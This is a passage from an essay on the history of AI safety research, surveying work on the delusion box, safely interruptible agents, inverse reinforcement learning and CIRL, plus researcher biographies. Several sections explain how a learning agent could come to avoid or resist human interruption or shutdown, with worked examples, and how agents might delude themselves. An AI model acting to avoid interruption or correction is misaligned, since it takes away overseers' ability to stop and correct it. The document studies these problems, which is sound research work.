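Bill Hibbard, who worked at a space science centre at the University of Wisconsin, had a different solution to the delusion box, which he explained using his dogs. He could not see them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. He cared about the dogs as represented in his mental model of the world, not the sight or sound of them. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear things that were not happening, but he would not change his beliefs about the dogs.

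He proposed building agents in the same way, in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model. An agent that fed itself false observations would know less about the world and usually be worse at getting what it valued.

Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the old value of s, v takes the old value of r, and s becomes true if exactly one of the old r and v was true. One time in a hundred, s takes the wrong value. The agent observes s and v but not r, and it scores a point whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also overwrite its own observations. It could then predict r from memory for a while, but errors would build up, because the chance that s has never been set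 wrongly after a hundred steps is only about 37 per cent. The agent needs its real observations to keep predicting r well, so it doesn't overwrite them. In the other example, an agent that observes the world scores 0.875 per step in the long run, while an agent that deludes itself scores 0.5.

The first example assumes that the agent can learn the right model, and Hibbard supported this assumption with a short Java program. The program tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the observed behaviour. Hibbard did not build the agent, and the paper's only program is this one, which tests candidate models against a fixed sequence.

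He also proved that an agent of this general kind will not rewrite its own utility function. The agent judges any proposed change by its current utility function, so replacing that function never looks like an improvement. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain.

Hibbard acknowledged the limits of his argument. His case against self-delusion rests on two examples, not on a theorem about a broad class of agents. In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe, so it would lose its reason to keep its observations accurate. The designers also have to describe what they value before they know what the agent's model will look like. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find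 what in its model matches "John Smith" and his health, and the paper assumes an algorithm that does this.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a shorter account of the same idea, notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent with an inaccurate model will fail in similarly simple ways long before self-delusion becomes an issue. Deep networks were about to make rapid progress on object recognition, the problem in this example. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book published two years after AlexNet, restates model-based utility in terms of programs that always finish, so that the model is at least finite. Theoretical work on AIXI's utility function has continued. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility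 functions, which required deciding how to treat programs that stop predicting partway through a history. Some researchers interpret such stopping as a chance of death.

### Interrupting a learner

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, came closest to the algorithms in use at the time. Orseau had moved to DeepMind, and Armstrong worked at FHI and was affiliated with MIRI. They imagined a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes, but if it learns from its interruptions, it will find that going outside often earns no reward, and it may stay inside and sort.

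MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes safe interruptibility as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that does not resist correction. Armstrong had earlier suggested giving an agent extra reward to make up for an interruption. In the 2016 paper, the red button instead switches the agent directly to a policy its designers have chosen, such as standing still, for as long as the interruption lasts. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as well as one that expects no more interruptions.

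An agent that counted the effects of interruptions when maximising its reward would fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of 0.5. One route gives 1 point per step but passes through a state where a human may interrupt, and another gives 0.9 per step with no interruptions. If nobody interrupts, the first route is worth 2 in total and the second 1.8. If interruptions work at least half the time, the first is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent avoids it for ever.

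Whether a learning algorithm has this problem depends on what it learns from. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step they move the estimate a little way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where continuing is worth 10. On half of the visits to that state, a human interrupts and makes the agent stop, which is worth 0. Without discounting, Q-learning's target is 10 whether or not the human interrupts, because it always uses the value of the best action available in the new state. Sarsa uses the value of the action that follows, so its target is 10 on half of the visits and 0 on the rest. If Sarsa's estimate starts at 10 and each update moves it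 a tenth of the way to the target, the first interruption lowers it to 9, an uninterrupted visit raises it to 9.1, and the next interruption lowers it to 8.19. Over many visits, it drifts towards 5. If another route is worth 7 and has no interruptions, the Q-learning agent will still choose the interrupted route, while the Sarsa agent will learn to avoid it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version computes its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

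The proofs need strong conditions. The number of states must be finite, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. If someone always interrupted the robot at the same place, it would never learn what lies beyond. Pressing the button therefore works only with a certain probability, which rises towards one over time. The paper also assumes that the designers have specified the reward correctly.

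Orseau and Armstrong also proved that a universal agent in the style of AIXI can be made safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. AIXI itself was unsuitable because earlier work had shown that it can fail to explore enough to become optimal even in the long run, and that its optimality depends entirely on its prior. They used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had defined in 2011, which follows the best policy for the first listed program that fits its history and occasionally explores at random, and they made it explore somewhat more often.

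Orseau and Armstrong presented this theorem as a counterexample to the concern, which they attributed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. The theorem shows that great learning ability need not lead to resistance. But its agent plans as if no one will ever interrupt it again, and an agent that expected future interruptions could still have a reason to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly without estimating values, could easily pass the test. They also thought that interruptions on a known schedule, such as every night at 2 a.m., might need a completely different solution.

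### An approximation that learned to play games

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version of AIXI that could run on a computer by replacing the two impossible parts of the calculation. Their agent replaces the sum over all programs with context tree weighting, which predicts the next symbol from the last few by averaging over many simple models that use different lengths of history. It replaces the search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, mostly for actions that look promising.

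They reported encouraging results on various problems that involved chance and hidden information. Hutter's 2012 survey mentions noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker with three cards. The same agent learned all of these by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought this had finally answered the complaint that his theory was only a theory.

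The work by Veness and colleagues is a borderline case for the sorting rule. They ran a real learner, and they wanted much the same thing as DeepMind did with its first Atari agent four years later, which was one agent that could learn several games from experience. But their agent kept statistics about short stretches of its history and did not learn layers of features from a screen. It contained no deep network, so the work belongs in class 2. The work was also not safety research. In principle someone could have given this agent a delusion box and watched what it did, but Ring and Orseau's paper two years later contains no experiments.

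### What the theory covers and leaves out

These works mostly describe how a learner behaves in the limit, once it has enough experience and if it always picks the best action by its own standards. Deriving this behaviour from a formula has advantages. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box does not depend on how the agent was built, and a designer could learn from it about a problem that would not appear in a weak system. Comparing Q-learning with Sarsa shows exactly which term in the update causes the trouble.

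The theory explains much less about how a deep network comes to behave as it does. AIXI starts with a complete list of hypotheses and discards the ones that fail, whereas a network has to develop its own internal features during training. To apply Hibbard's idea to a network, a designer would have to find the representation of John Smith among millions of weights. AIXI generalises from past experience by favouring short programs, but a network trained on limited examples may generalise differently. AIXI also has no training process, so nothing in it corresponds to a bad choice of starting weights or to the oscillations that experience replay helped to prevent in the Atari agent.

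The gap between theory and practice could be wide even when both involved Q-learning. The Atari agent used a form of Q-learning, so its target, like the one in Orseau and Armstrong's interruptibility theorem, contained the value of the best next action. But their proof is about a table with a separate entry for each state and action, all of which the agent visits again and again. The Atari agent could never have visited every possible screen even once. Its estimates for different screens depended on the same weights, so an interruption in one place could change its behaviour in another. The theorem does not establish whether this would happen in a network.

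Hutter called his method "top-down" because it starts from a general principle and works towards practical approximations. He wrote that most AI research works from the bottom up by improving particular algorithms, and he hoped that the two approaches would eventually meet.

The table sorts a selection of nine works from this tradition by the kind of research each involved. All nine are about learning agents or the theory behind them, which is enough to refute the weaker charge, but none involves hands-on work with a deep network. Six address a safety question, and none of those six reports an experiment with a running agent. Only the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI reports one, and its purpose was to show that the theory could lead to a practical algorithm. Several of the researchers, including Hutter and Veness, were academics outside MIRI and FHI, so their papers are weaker evidence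 about what those two institutes did.

| First public version | Work | Learner | What the authors proved, argued or ran | Class | Safety question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Hutter | AIXI | Defined the agent and argued that it is the most intelligent possible | 1 | No |
| 2009 | Veness and colleagues | Approximation of AIXI | Ran it on small games and similar problems | 2 | No |
| 2011 | Orseau and Ring's companion paper | Variants of AIXI that can change their own programs | Analysed self-modification and mortality | 1 | Yes |
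| 2011 | Ring and Orseau | Four variants of AIXI | Argued that three of them use the delusion box | 1 | Yes |
| 2011 | Dewey's *Learning What to Value* | Value learner | Defined an agent that is uncertain about its utility function | 1 | Yes |
| 2011 | Hibbard | Agent that learns a small model of its environment | Proved that it avoids self-delusion in a simple example; checked candidate models by computer | 2 | Yes |
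| 2015 | Armstrong | Value learners | Found conditions under which they steer their own learning, and an agent that does not | 1 | Yes |
| 2015 | *On the Computability of AIXI* | AIXI | Studied how far from computable it is | 1 | No |
| 2016 | Orseau and Armstrong | Q-learning, Sarsa and a universal agent | Proved which of them are safely interruptible, and repaired Sarsa | 2 | Yes |

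## Inverse reinforcement learning

Dewey's value learner needs a rule for treating a person's behaviour as evidence about what they value, but Dewey left its designers to write that rule. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offers one by looking for a reward that would explain what the person does. Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem and gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was not about AI risk. They expected IRL to help machines learn skills from experts, or help scientists work out what reward a natural system is maximising.

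### What behaviour implies about reward

Suppose each state has a fixed reward, and write V(s) for the return a person gets by starting in state s and behaving as observed from then on. The behaviour is optimal if no other action would ever lead somewhere better:

Σ P(s′ | s, observed action) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), for every state s and action a

Each sum is over the possible next states s′. V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can therefore calculate exactly which rewards are consistent with a given behaviour.

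For example, suppose Anna's flat has a study and a kitchen. At each step she can stay or change rooms, and she always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let K and S be the rewards for being in the kitchen and the study. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the kitchen for ever is worth 10K, and starting in the study and then moving to the kitchen is worth S + 9K. Her behaviour is optimal whenever 10K ≥ S + 9K, which simplifies to K ≥ S. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study would explain what she does, and so would 100 and 99, or −5 and −6.

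A reward of zero in both rooms would also explain why Anna goes to the kitchen. If nothing she does affects her reward, then everything she does is optimal. The same is true of any behaviour in any environment, because both sides of every inequality that defines optimal behaviour are zero, so watching her for longer cannot rule out a zero reward.

Ng and Russell therefore needed another way to choose between rewards. They preferred rewards that make the observed action better than the next best one by a wide margin, summed over all states, and they subtracted a penalty of λ (lambda) times the total size of the rewards. In Anna's case the score is 2(K − S) − λ(|K| + |S|). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice for any λ below 2 is K = 1 and S = −1. For any λ above 2, the best choice is zero in both rooms. The result depends on the λ that the programmer picked, and Anna's behavior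 gives no evidence of which value is right. Amin and Singh had the same problem in their experiments, where the estimated rewards began to collapse to zero when λ reached about 1.

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), Ng and Russell used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, on small, simple test problems, some with finitely many states and some with continuous states. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe their algorithm for unknown environments as not very practical but an important first step.

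Despite this ambiguity, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it might never recover that function. This is enough for a program that only imitates an expert in a familiar setting, but not for a machine that will use the reward to decide what to do in situations the expert never faced, which is the case that concerns AI risk researchers.

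### Rationality and reward

The inequalities also assume that the person never makes a mistake. Much later work replaces this assumption with a softmax rule, under which people choose better options more often, but not always. If two options A and B have rewards U(A) and U(B), the rule is

P(A) = e^(α·U(A)) / ( e^(α·U(A)) + e^(α·U(B)) )

The number α (alpha) measures how rational the person is. If α is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they pick the better option more often.

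Suppose someone picks A over B in 90 of 100 choices. The odds in favour of A are then 9 to 1, and according to the rule these odds equal e raised to the power α · (U(A) − U(B)). The estimate that best fits the data is therefore

α · (U(A) − U(B)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The data determine only this product. α could be 2.2 and A better by 1, or α could be 0.22 and A better by 10. Another thousand choices between A and B would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but would not show which pair of values is correct. Even the sign is uncertain, since someone who prefers B by 1 and has an α of −2.2 would also pick A nine times in ten. Researchers usually assume that α is not negative, which is reasonable, but they can't learn this from the choices.

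Multiplying every reward by ten would not change how a reward-maximising machine acts, but the ambiguity still matters because people are more rational about some choices than others. Suppose a woman picks the better of two sandwiches 90 per cent of the time, and does the same with flats. Sandwiches are easy to compare, so α might be 2.2 and the difference in reward 1. Flats are harder to compare, so α might be 0.22 and the difference 10. A machine that assumed she was equally rational about both would conclude that getting the better flat mattered no more to her than getting the better sandwich, and it might sacrifice the flat for the sandwich.

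### Experiments with mazes

Amin and Singh, at the University of Michigan, argued that some of the ambiguity is superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so choosing between them is like choosing between dollars and cents. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environment where someone observed the agent. For example, an agent in a maze may always take the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps the agent also gets a smaller reward from a square y on the way. An observer could distinguish these explanations by adding walls, so that the agent has to choose between a long walk to x and a short one to y.

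An observer who could redesign the environment at will would provably need few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each round. With 100 states, this takes seven rounds, and finding the worst state takes seven more. The observer then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each round can test all these states at once, and ten rounds place each reward within about a thousandth of the full range. The method fails only if the agent gets the same reward everywhere, because it might then do anything.

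Amin and Singh acknowledged that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings, so they also tested a weaker observer who could only add walls to a maze of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. An algorithm that chose each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible reduced the largest error to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, while the better of two methods that chose mazes at random reduced it to about 0.97.

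These figures come from a version in which the observer sees what the agent would do in every square and the agent always acts optimally. Neither condition holds for people. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 robotics text, still describes IRL as "inherently ill-posed".

### People with biases and false beliefs

Human mistakes are often systematic, but a softmax rule treats them all as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A program that attributes their smoking to preference plus some noise may predict it very well but still get their values wrong.

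Their model includes two kinds of systematic error. A person may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, or may be inconsistent over time, which the model represents with hyperbolic discounting. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k controls the strength of the effect. If k is 1, a person will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. They will also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they will change their mind and take the $100.

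Evans and colleagues applied the model to imaginary people walking around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee her own changes of mind. She sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth is "sophisticated", so she expects to be tempted and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and uses Bayesian updating to find which combinations fit such routes. Alice's route could mean that she chooses very erratically. It could also mean that she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. If she valued it much more, she would have resisted the doughnuts. When the program also allows for false beliefs, Beth's route could mean that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't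 know it was closed. The program keeps a probability for each explanation instead of picking one.

The researchers had no independent way to know what an imaginary diner values, so they compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 participants rated several explanations, and the highest ratings went to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another, participants wrote their own explanations without being told the diner's preferences or knowledge, and the program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

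The last experiment showed a diner choosing doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed. Evans and colleagues called this a majority, but their margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly divided. Agreement with people is also limited evidence that the program was right, since people misjudge each other's preferences. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard for judging the program and using more realistic tasks as priorities for future work.

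The program calculated by enumerating possibilities and contained no neural network. Its improved account of human error also made preferences harder to infer, because each bias in the model is another possible explanation for the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related difficulty, in which the machine watches people who are still learning how to act well, and shows that some guarantees about inferring their preferences are impossible.

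### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Another approach treats the person as a participant who can help the machine learn. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described two faults in using ordinary IRL to give machines the right objectives. First, a robot that observed someone's morning routine and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Making the robot's objective the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, fixes this. Second, IRL assumes that the human acts as if no robot were there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would point out where the spare coffee is, and a good student would ask what the buttons do.

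Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human values. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Because they share the same reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn, without any separate instruction to do so.

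Games in which two players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other may have seen. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule for what to do under each possible θ. This turns the game into a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). With 100 positions on a map and ten possible values of θ, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states. The proof also implies that the robot can play optimally by tracking its current probabilities for θ, without remembering the whole history.

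The number of rules is still a difficulty. If the human has five actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has to consider 5^10 rules, nearly ten million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later gave a way to avoid this exponential growth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that the reduction assumes both players can be programmed to follow an agreed plan, which is impossible when one is a person.

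A short game about office supplies shows that expert demonstrations are not always the best ones. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. But if the robot assumes it is watching such an expert, it can infer from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

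Making one of each brings a total of 51 over both moves, while making two staples and then 90 more brings 92 · (1 − θ). She therefore does better by making one of each than by making two staples if θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. The same argument for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.55. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea with a simulated robot on a grid. The reward came from 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point, with random weights between −1 and 1. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot inferred the weights using maximum entropy IRL, which applies the softmax rule to whole paths instead of single choices. It then acted alone, starting from a random position.

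"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared an expert's path with an instructive one for 500 random sets of reward weights. To find an instructive path, the program balanced the reward along the way against how well the path would convey the true weights to the robot. In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while the instructive path visits both of the good areas. Instructive paths gave better results on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost through not knowing the true weights. The F statistic, which compares the difference between methods with the random variation, was above 962 in every case, so the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

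However, no people took part, and the simulated human knew how the robot would interpret its path. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of teaching would work, but not that people teach this way. The robot also learned best when it expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfect, because many rewards can share the same best path. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that CIRL uses a single environment and so does not remove the ambiguity of IRL.

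### IRL with deep networks

In the work described so far, the reward was either a table of numbers or a simple formula based on features that a programmer had chosen. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to calculate each state's reward from a description of that state. To train the network, their program predicts how often a person would visit each state if they maximised the current reward with some noise, and compares this with how often the demonstrators visited it. If the demonstrators pass through a square 0.6 times per journey on average, and the program predicts 0.2 times, the reward for that square should rise. Backpropagation then calculates how to change the network's weights to raise it.

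They tested the method on artificial maps and demonstrations, with 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions chosen at random. On one standard test it did about as well as the best existing method but needed more demonstrations. On a new test, a square had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue and a negative reward if exactly five were. The network learned this pattern much better than the other methods did. Most experiments used only two hidden layers, but one set used a five-layer network that also learned its own spatial features.

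*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) applied the approach to a real robot, using costs, which are negative rewards. No one can calculate how often a robot arm would follow each of its possible movements, so the program estimates this from the robot's own attempts. It adjusts a neural network to give lower costs to the human demonstrations and higher costs to the robot's movements, then trains the robot to reduce its cost, collects new attempts and repeats. The networks were tiny for the time, with between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks, compared with 60 million for AlexNet.

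The robot had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another, and people demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by guiding its arm. For the pouring task, Finn and colleagues also trained a network to extract the position of the target cup from camera images. The robot placed the plate correctly every time, while an earlier IRL method never did. It poured the almonds successfully in 84.7 per cent of trials, against 10 per cent for the earlier method. With a simpler cost function in place of the network, it always failed. Finn and colleagues had also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

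Their use of a neural network worsened the ambiguity of IRL, because a network can represent many more cost functions than a simple formula can, so more of them will fit the same demonstrations. They had to add two terms to the training objective, one favouring costs that change steadily over time and one favouring costs that fall as the task progresses. They also tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, but found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

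The learned cost was often unreliable when Finn and colleagues reused it. When the robot learned to pour at a new cup position using a previously learned cost function, it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. It reached 84.7 per cent when it continued to learn the cost while training for the new position. Finn and colleagues suggested that one could keep the robot's learned behaviour and discard the cost function. This makes sense for pouring almonds, but it would not help someone who wants a machine to learn a person's values and apply them in new situations. Finn and colleagues reported the result as a robotics problem, but an AI risk researcher could have learned from it that a reward which explains the demonstrations may still fail when a machine optimises it afresh.

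### The authors and their motives

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were motivated by concern about AI risk. They opened with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines that pursue the wrong purpose and cannot be stopped, and they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the long-term implications. Their funders included the Future of Life Institute, which supports work on risks from advanced technology, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

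The work of Evans and colleagues is less obviously safety research. They began with social networks and recommendations, and wrote that people will delegate choices to AI systems only if they can rely on the systems to act on their values. They did not discuss catastrophe, but an FLI grant supported all three of them, and whether a machine will mistake a person's weaknesses for their values is a safety question.

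Amin and Singh discussed psychologists, mice and marketing, but not AI risk. Wulfmeier and colleagues, who belonged to a mobile robotics group at Oxford, the same university as FHI, didn't discuss AI risk either. Finn and colleagues, funded by the US Navy, the US Army and the National Science Foundation, wanted robots to learn tasks whose cost functions are hard to write down.

The groups overlapped, however. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both the CIRL paper and *Guided Cost Learning*, which appeared about three months apart, and Finn and colleagues thanked Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the CIRL paper, for discussions. In August 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell's leadership (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Its co-principal investigators included Abbeel, Dragan and Singh, according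 to TerraSwarm (2016), a research programme that funded another of Abbeel's projects. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) described Russell's advocacy of AI safety research as a recent development.

Abbeel had been working on IRL since at least 2004, so his robotics research cannot have started as a response to the concerns of 2016. By 2016, AI risk researchers had allies with extensive practical experience with deep networks. But those allies' IRL papers on safety used small models without deep networks, and their IRL papers that used deep networks were about robotics. All seven works in the table are machine learning research, so they add to the evidence against the weaker charge, but none is the hands-on work on a safety question that a critic making the stronger charge would ask for.

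| Class | First public version | Work | What the authors proved or ran | Safety question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2000 | Ng and Russell | Derived the condition for optimal behaviour; ran IRL on small problems | No |
| 2 | 2004 | Abbeel and Ng | Proved that a program can match an expert without recovering the reward | No |
| 2 | 2015 | Evans and colleagues | Inferred preferences from biased choices; compared the results with human judgements | Yes |
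| 2 | January 2016 | Amin and Singh | Proved how far experiments can remove ambiguity; tested this in mazes | No |
| 2 | June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Defined CIRL, reduced it to a single-agent problem and compared demonstrations on a grid | Yes |
| 3 | 2015 | Wulfmeier and colleagues | Trained networks to calculate rewards on artificial maps | No |
| 3 | March 2016 | Finn and colleagues | Trained networks to calculate costs for simulated and real robots | No |

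## People worried about AI risk who worked with deep networks

The Berkeley researchers mostly kept their safety questions and their deep networks in separate papers. A handful of other people worried about AI risk and also trained deep networks for a living, and they are the best evidence against the stronger charge. For five people, the table dates the earliest clear evidence of concern about the risk, of hands-on work, and of hands-on work on a safety question.

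| Person | Concern about AI risk | Hands-on work | Hands-on work on a safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | 2015, mainly planning and managing | No clear case before 2017 |
| David Krueger | 2013, by his own account | 2013 | No clear case before 2017 |
| Dario Amodei | June 2016 | 2015 | December 2016 |
| Chris Olah | June 2016 | 2015 | June 2015, on a generous reading |
| Jan Leike | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 |

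### Shane Legg at DeepMind

Legg came from the same tradition as AIXI. He took his doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he spoke very candidly about AI's dangers in a 2011 interview with LessWrong. He called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. The index to the series, *Interview series on risks from AI*, also lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Orseau, co-inventor of the delusion box.

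At the end of 2011, several months before AlexNet, Legg repeated a forecast that human-level AI would most likely arrive around 2025, with an average estimate of 2028, unless something like a nuclear war intervened. He expected a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years, with nearly all of these abilities learned instead of programmed. The forecast was about learning in general, so it is only partial evidence against the claim that AI risk researchers failed to foresee deep learning, but it is the kind of dated prediction that Yudkowsky could not supply when Ngo asked.

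Legg's name is not on the 2013 Atari paper, but it is on the 2015 version in *Nature*. That version lists him among the ten authors who worked out the problem and the technical framework and the four people who managed the project, but not among the four who developed and tested the algorithms. This is hands-on work only in a loose sense, though anyone running such a project would have learned a lot about how networks succeed and fail. Joel Veness, who had led the work on the AIXI approximation, also helped design the 2015 agent and the system for testing it, so there was a path from Hutter's theory to deep networks well before 2016. Neither paper addresses a safety question.

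### David Krueger in Montreal

Krueger went into deep learning because he was worried about AI. In 2026 he recalled signing up in late 2012 for an online course on neural networks taught by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet. He had assumed that human-level AI was probably a century away, but the course persuaded him that it might take only a couple of decades. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, which he considered the best place in the world for deep learning then.

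Krueger wanted to know whether the experts had good reasons not to worry. He found that a few were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, but most had hardly thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he said that it would eat the earth and that anything later was hard to predict. The others looked at him as if he were crazy.

The argument became more serious after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and, in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an open letter on AI research. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and a leading figure in deep learning, played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the interview to his research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He quoted FLI's research priorities on why a system might avoid being switched off, and pointed out that corrigibility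 was still an open problem. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

So the arguments of AI risk researchers reached at least one leading deep learning group, where someone who trained networks himself defended them. But the thread was only a discussion, and Krueger's early papers were about modelling data and training networks more reliably. By his count, he was the second person to enter AI largely out of concern about human extinction, after Owain Evans, whose program for inferring the preferences of imaginary diners contained no neural network. Krueger could easily have missed someone, and his count leaves out people like Legg, who may have had other reasons for going into AI. Still, if he is even roughly right, very few people had gone into deep learning for this reason by 2013.

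### Deep learning researchers and Stuart Russell

Russell began to speak publicly about the risk in 2013, at a panel at a major AI conference. He was a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Krueger hoped that Russell's reputation would end the idea that no serious researcher was worried. The idea persisted among Krueger's colleagues, who dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", a term for methods that predate machine learning as a whole.

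This description of Russell was wrong, since he had helped to define inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. But if practitioners regarded him as an outsider, they are unlikely to have counted his papers on the subject, which are among the usual counterexamples, as engagement with deep learning. Citing them would probably not have impressed anyone in Bengio's group.

The evidence for this is one man's memory, more than ten years later, of people he was arguing with. Calling Russell old-fashioned was also a convenient way to avoid his argument, which did not depend on what work had made him famous. The neglect was mutual. Krueger remembers Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known deep learning researchers, dismissing the danger, although Bengio soon came to think it was good for a few people to study it. Andrew Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

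### Amodei and Olah before 2016

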